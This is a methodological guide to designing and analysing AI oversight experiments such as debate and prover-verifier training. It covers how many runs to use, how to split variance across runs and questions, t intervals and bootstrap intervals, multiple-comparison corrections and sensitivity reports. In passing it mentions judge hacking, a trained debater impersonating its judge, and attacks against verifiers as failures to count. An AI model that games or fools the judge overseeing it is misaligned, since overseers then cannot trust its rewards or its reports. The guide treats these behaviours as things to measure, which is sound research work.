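The costs are based on an estimate by Wells and colleagues that a 100-step run of their four-turn debate with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model costs about $250. A baseline without a critic would cost less, and a larger model could easily cost ten times as much.

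The formula treats σ as known. In practice, researchers have to estimate it from the same few runs, so they use the t distribution, which has a higher threshold. With three runs per method, a difference must exceed 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. When the formula gives more than about ten runs per method, adding one more is a good correction. For smaller studies, statistical software can calculate the exact number, as in the fourth column.

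Verma uses the same formula and warns against replacing σ with the variation between checkpoints of one run or with the sampling error of a test.

### A pilot gives only a rough spread

Teams usually estimate σ from a few pilot runs, and the estimate can be badly wrong. If scores are normally distributed, three runs underestimate σ about 63% of the time, and the 95% interval for σ extends from about half the estimate to six times it. The uncertainty in n is much greater because n depends on σ². If three pilot runs have a standard deviation of one point, applying the formula across that interval gives anywhere from 1 to 155 runs per method for a two-point gain. With 20 pilot runs and the same standard deviation, the range is about 2 to 8.

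As an example, Colas and colleagues compared two versions of a control algorithm on HalfCheetah. Five runs of each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that five runs of each would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and ten runs 19% of the time. With ten runs of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

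Their power calculation slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because it uses a one-sided test, although the pilot's p-value of 0.1 is two-sided. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs. The pilot also gave poor estimates of the standard deviations. The second version's was the smaller of the two in the pilot (990) but the larger in the main experiment (1,454).

In another example from Colas and colleagues, a team that underestimates the spread by 40% would choose 7 runs when it needs 17. Its chance of detecting the difference would then be a little under half. They recommend 20 pilot runs and a larger main experiment than the formula suggests.

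Few oversight teams can do 20 pilot runs, but they can instead plan for a larger spread than the pilot found. Doubling the estimate from three runs, or multiplying the estimate from five by 1.6, leaves about a 20% chance that the true spread is larger still. Teams should also fix the total number of runs before comparing the methods, because adding runs until the difference becomes significant produces false positives more than 5% of the time.

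### When to buy runs and when to buy questions

The choice of questions and the sampling of answers add their own noise. Suppose each method has R training runs, every model answers the same Q questions, and it answers each one K times. The variance of the measured difference between two methods is

2σ²ᵣ/R + σ²_q/Q + 2σ²ᵣ_q/(RQ) + 2σ²ₐ/(RQK).

- σᵣ is the spread in overall ability between training runs of one method.
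- σ_q is the spread between questions in the true gain, because one method may help a lot on some questions and not at all on others.
- σᵣ_q is the interaction, meaning how far individual runs are unusually good or bad at particular questions.
- σₐ is the spread between repeated answers by one model to one question.

Training more models reduces every term except the second, and testing on more questions reduces every term except the first. Collecting more answers per question from each model reduces only the last term. Estimating the interaction separately takes at least two answers per question from each model, because with only one, it can't be separated from sampling noise.

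The example below uses invented but plausible values of 20 points for σ_q, 15 for σᵣ_q and 40 for σₐ. At the prices Wells and colleagues used, generating a debate for testing, without training on it, costs about 0.23 cents. The costs below include this testing.

| Runs per method | Questions | Answers per question | Total cost | Standard error if runs vary by 1 point | Standard error if runs vary by 5 points |
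|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 1 | $1,500 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 500 | 8 | $1,600 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 8 | $1,700 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 500 | 8 | $6,200 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 2,000 | 8 | $6,900 | 0.6 | 2.1 |

If runs vary by one point, the team should first add repeated answers and more questions, which together halve the standard error for about $200. Variation between runs then accounts for two-thirds of the variance, so any further money should go on more runs. If runs vary by five points, extra questions hardly help, and the team needs more runs instead. The table leaves out the cost of writing questions with reliable answers, which can be far higher than the cost of running them.

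A bigger test can do little to reduce variation between training runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) retrained one speech-recognition model with six seeds and compared its error rates for speakers with different accents. Increasing the test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the interval for a single model nine times narrower, probably in large part because one accent originally had only 51 recordings. The standard deviation between seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

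Collecting several answers per question is often the most efficient way to make a result more precise. Miller gives an example in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of a model's average score by a third. Four answers reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. In another example, the smallest difference that a 198-question test can detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten.

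Lowering the temperature so that the model always gives the same answer is a poor substitute. It changes the model's behaviour, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variance between questions, which sampling more answers to each question can't reduce.

### Pairing and grouping questions

If both methods face the same questions, the analysis should subtract their scores question by question before averaging. The variance then falls whenever the two methods find the same questions hard. If the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, as in an example from Miller, pairing halves the variance. (The paper gives the reduction as a third, which is an arithmetic slip.)

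*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) combines pairing with repeated answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, unpaired scores from single answers must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Using both methods reduces this to two to four points. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, at least after pairing.

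In one of Wang's examples, two models trained from the same starting point differed by 1.7 standard errors on a software engineering test. Averaging each model's answers over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors. But the checkpoints came from one training run of each method, so the larger figure only strengthens the evidence that those two runs differed.

Questions often come in groups, such as several about one story. Let dᵢ be the difference between the methods on question i and d̄ the average over all n questions. The clustered standard error is

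(1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄) )² ),

where the inner sum covers the questions in group c. If a story favours one method on all its questions, the deviations add up before squaring and the standard error grows. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages, Miller found that grouping the translations raised a model's standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. In oversight experiments, the groups could be stories, debate topics or human judges.

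This formula needs a reasonably large number of groups, so it isn't suitable when the groups are just three training runs. A t interval over runs is safer.

### Intervals over a few runs

The simplest analysis gives each trained model one score and calculates a t interval from those scores. Comparing two groups of models this way still requires choosing whether to assume that their scores are equally spread. *PRIOR* (2026), for example, compares two sets of fine-tuning data for preparing a model for reinforcement learning, with three runs each. The averages are 69.58% and 67.47%, and the standard deviations are 0.19 and 1.08 points.

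An ordinary t-test, which assumes that both methods have the same spread, gives an interval of 0.4 to 3.9 points for the difference, so the difference is significant. Welch's version allows different spreads and gives −0.5 to 4.7, which includes zero, so the difference is no longer significant. Each spread is estimated from three runs, so the gap between them could be due to chance. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's version, and with so few runs it is the more cautious choice.

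Some teams use the same seeds for both of the methods they compare and subtract the scores seed by seed. This can narrow the interval if a shared seed gives both methods the same problems in the same order. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a new algorithm beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points on three shared seeds. The interval for the average gain is 1.8 to 2.6 points with pairing and 1.0 to 3.4 without it.

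Three pairs are too few to establish that seeds have shared effects. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* also used three shared seeds. Pairing its six runs by seed narrows the interval for the gain in the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds. The interval is about −3 to 10 points without pairing and about 1 to 6 points with it. In the same runs, pairing widens the interval for the gain in the chance that a single attempt succeeds. A team should therefore decide whether to pair before it sees the results, rather than choose the narrower interval afterward.

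A hierarchical bootstrap accounts for variation across both runs and questions. It draws a random set of runs for each method with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws questions, or whole groups of questions, the same way and uses the same questions for every run. It recalculates the difference between methods and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences form the interval.

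The bootstrap works badly with three runs. Each resample has a 1/27 chance, or 3.7%, of containing only the lowest run. Since this is more than 2.5%, the "95%" interval for a method's average extends from its lowest run to its highest. For a symmetric distribution, the range of three runs contains the true average only 75% of the time. Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups, and with five runs per group the bootstrap wrongly indicated a difference about 10% of the time. They advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

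Agarwal and colleagues got reliable bootstrap intervals from about ten runs, but they trained a separate model for each of 26 Atari games, so they could resample runs independently for every game. A debate experiment usually runs the same trained model on all the tests, so the bootstrap has to keep each run's scores together.

They also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and varies less between experiments than the median. It helps little with only a few runs of one task. A quarter of three runs is less than one run, so many programs would discard nothing. It is also the wrong summary for failures, because it can leave them out. If four runs score 76, 75, 74 and 40, it discards the 76 and the 40 and gives 74.5.

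When a method either works or collapses, researchers should report how many runs collapsed. If none of ten runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is 20%, a team needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

### Many comparisons and null results

A team that tests whether debate helps each of five judges, using a 0.05 threshold, has about a 23% chance of at least one false positive if debate helps none of them and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01 for each. Keeping 80% power at 0.01 takes about 50% more runs than at 0.05.

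The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Ginjala and colleagues used it for their comparisons between groups of speakers. With five tests, the thresholds for the p-values, ordered from smallest to largest, are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and every result up to the last one below its threshold counts as significant. For p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, three results are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg and one under Bonferroni. Bonferroni suits a study with one main claim, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search through many settings. With either method, the team should count every comparison it made, including those it leaves out of the paper.

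Even with corrections, a result needs an interval across the units that the claim is about. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points on three of five pairings and gave no benefit on the other two. If the gains on those two were zero, a 95% t interval for the average gain across pairings would include zero, whatever the other three gains were within that range. The three gains are still convincing for their own pairings, but five results that differ this much are a poor guide to how debate would affect a new pairing.

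For a null result, the interval matters more than the p-value. *The Illusion of Diversity* reports a difference of 0.4 points between its algorithm and a rival, with an interval of −0.3 to 1.1. The two algorithms are practically equivalent if a difference of less than two points is unimportant, but the question is still open if one point would matter. A team has to choose this margin in advance, because otherwise it could pick one just wide enough to contain its interval. Showing that two equally good methods differ by less than two points takes about a third more runs than detecting a two-point gain.

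An interval can also support a claim about a trade-off. *QLPO* shortened a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 27% on average, while accuracy went from 68.7% to 69.0%. With three runs per method, the interval for the change in accuracy is about −0.7 to 1.3 points, so any loss was probably small. The size of the reduction in length is very uncertain, with an interval of roughly 300 to 4,700 tokens.

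### What a sensitivity report should contain

Confidence intervals assume that the prompts, judge and hyperparameters stay fixed. A sensitivity report describes what happens when they change. For a debate experiment, the report should begin with how the team chose its settings. Each method should get the same number of trial runs and similar effort on prompts, and the baseline should also get the best settings that earlier papers found for it. Eimer and colleagues found that settings can look better on the seeds used to select them than on others, so the final comparison should use new seeds.

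The next part is a grid of settings. Suppose the team tries two learning rates, two judges and two judge prompts. This gives eight combinations, and running both debate and the baseline once on each takes 16 runs. Only debate has critiques, so its eight runs can also cover two word limits for critiques, with each limit appearing equally often alongside each of the other settings. At $250 a run, the grid costs $4,000.

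If runs have a standard deviation of one point and the settings affect both methods about equally, the average difference between debate and the baseline has a standard error of 0.5 points. That is as precise as eight repeats of one configuration, and the result applies to more than one configuration. The design is less precise about which settings change debate's advantage. For example, the change in that advantage between the two learning rates has a standard error of one point.

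With only one run per combination, researchers also can't separate the effect of a combination from random variation due to its seed. Ginjala and colleagues had this problem when they crossed three seeds with three model settings. Repeating two of the combinations for each method would add four runs and $1,000, and would give at least a rough measure of variation between seeds.

Judges and judge prompts are much easier to vary in studies without training, because a new judge can score the saved debates. A new judge can also score saved debates from a training experiment, but this only tests how it would score the finished players, not the different players that training with it would have produced.

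The report should show every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with the reason for stopping them. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* lists results for all three of its seeds, so readers can see that the main experiment, which used seed 42, had the largest gains. With that seed, the new method raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 1.0 point, but with the other two it lowered that chance by 0.1 and 0.5 points. The chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts rose with all three seeds, by 4.4 points in the main experiment and by 3.4 and 2.3 points with the other two.

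*WinDOM* repeats only its best configuration, so readers can't tell how much results vary for the other configurations or whether the best one was partly lucky. It does describe exactly what its seed controls, including which 8,000 prompts the model trains on and their order.

The team should also choose its checkpoint rule before training, such as using the last checkpoint or the average of the last few. If it wants to report the best checkpoint, it should select that checkpoint on one set of questions and measure it on another. For a method meant for tasks without an answer key, the main result should come from a rule that doesn't need one. The judge's reward is a poor basis for such a rule, because judge hacking raises it.

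Every error bar needs a label explaining what it shows. A conference checklist printed in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) asks researchers to state which source of variation an error bar covers, how they calculated it, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) sets a good example for single-run studies by stating that each configuration was trained once and that its intervals "do not describe variation across training runs".

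### When a large run can't be repeated

Some training runs cost too much to repeat, so requiring five runs of every experiment would rule out work on the most capable models. One run can still be enough for certain claims. If a model learns to impersonate its judge in a single run, that proves it can happen. One run can also be enough to describe a particular model that a company plans to release.

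Verma accepts a single seed when measurements within that run can bound the likely error. The example is a technique that speeds up text generation by having a small model draft words for a larger one to check. The number of accepted words varied little between prompts and temperatures, so Verma put the error at about two points either way. This reasoning does not extend to a two-point gain in accuracy from training, because the variation between runs can't be estimated from one run. Verma also retracted a claim, based on one seed, that a model with 4-bit weights performed as well as one with 16-bit weights.

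A very large difference between two single runs can be convincing if other experiments provide an estimate of σ, the standard deviation between runs. Two runs of the same method differ by more than 2.77σ only 5% of the time. Ginjala and colleagues use this threshold to compare systems trained once each. It is about 3 points if σ is 1 point and 14 points if σ is 5. The true difference must be about 4σ to have an 80% chance of passing the threshold.

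The estimate of σ has to come from runs with similar training and the same outcome measure. In their speech model, the error rate varied between seeds by 0.04 points on familiar recordings and by 8.57 points on a different collection. More training data did not consistently reduce the spread, which rose by 37% on their main measure of fairness when the data increased from 100 to 460 hours of speech. They describe their estimates of the required number of runs as accurate only to an order of magnitude.

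Small-scale repeats can supply much of the missing evidence. A developer that spends $1 million on one large debate run could use 1% of that sum to pay for 40 of the $250 runs. These could show how often hacking appears, which settings prevent it, and roughly how much the results vary. They could not show how large the gain is in the large model, which may be better at both solving problems and fooling the judge. But the developer could use them to predict the large run's result before it starts, and the accuracy of that prediction would help show whether the pattern extends to larger models.

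A team can also repeat only the last part of a large run from a saved checkpoint. This misses any variation from the earlier part, so it gives a minimum for the spread between runs. Reducing that spread lets a team use fewer runs. Verma's 4-bit runs varied about a third as much as the 16-bit ones, which cut the number of runs needed for one comparison from 56 per method to about 7.

Researchers should do repeat runs early in a project. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had written down five conclusions about their Greek training data before they repeated a run with new seeds, and the variation they found overturned all five. They report that this check took one extra training run.

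### Minimum standards for each kind of experiment

Five runs per method give about 79% power to detect a gain of twice the standard deviation between runs, which makes five a reasonable minimum for most training experiments. Studies without training need more people or model pairings rather than more runs. If each person judges one debate, detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% takes about 290 people in each group. A sign test across model pairings needs at least six pairings to reach significance, and with only six, all the results must point the same way.

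| Experiment | Minimum to repeat | What to report | Checks to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with human judges | About 290 judges per group for a ten-point gain, and dozens of unrelated topics | Difference between formats, clustered by judge and topic | Evidence without arguments; an adviser that chooses its own answer |
| Debate between untrained models | Six pairings, several datasets and about 1,000 questions for each pairing | Paired differences within each pairing, and an interval across pairings | Several judge prompts; a judge working alone; a review of the answer key |
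| Training debaters | Five runs per method, or six for a two-point gain with a one-point spread | t interval over runs, and the number of runs with judge hacking | A baseline at debate's learning rate; several word limits; a critic that does not learn |
| Prover-verifier training | Five complete runs, each starting from the first round | Accuracy and ease of checking for every run | New attackers against the final verifier; human readers; a prover that can reason privately |
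| Adversarial training | Five runs per method | Results under the strongest attack, with the number of attempts | Attacks absent from training; a grader that did not supply the reward |
| Self-play and multi-agent training | Five runs per method, or 14 to look for a failure that affects one run in five | Every run's score, and the share of runs that fail | Partners and opponents from other runs; equal tuning for each method |
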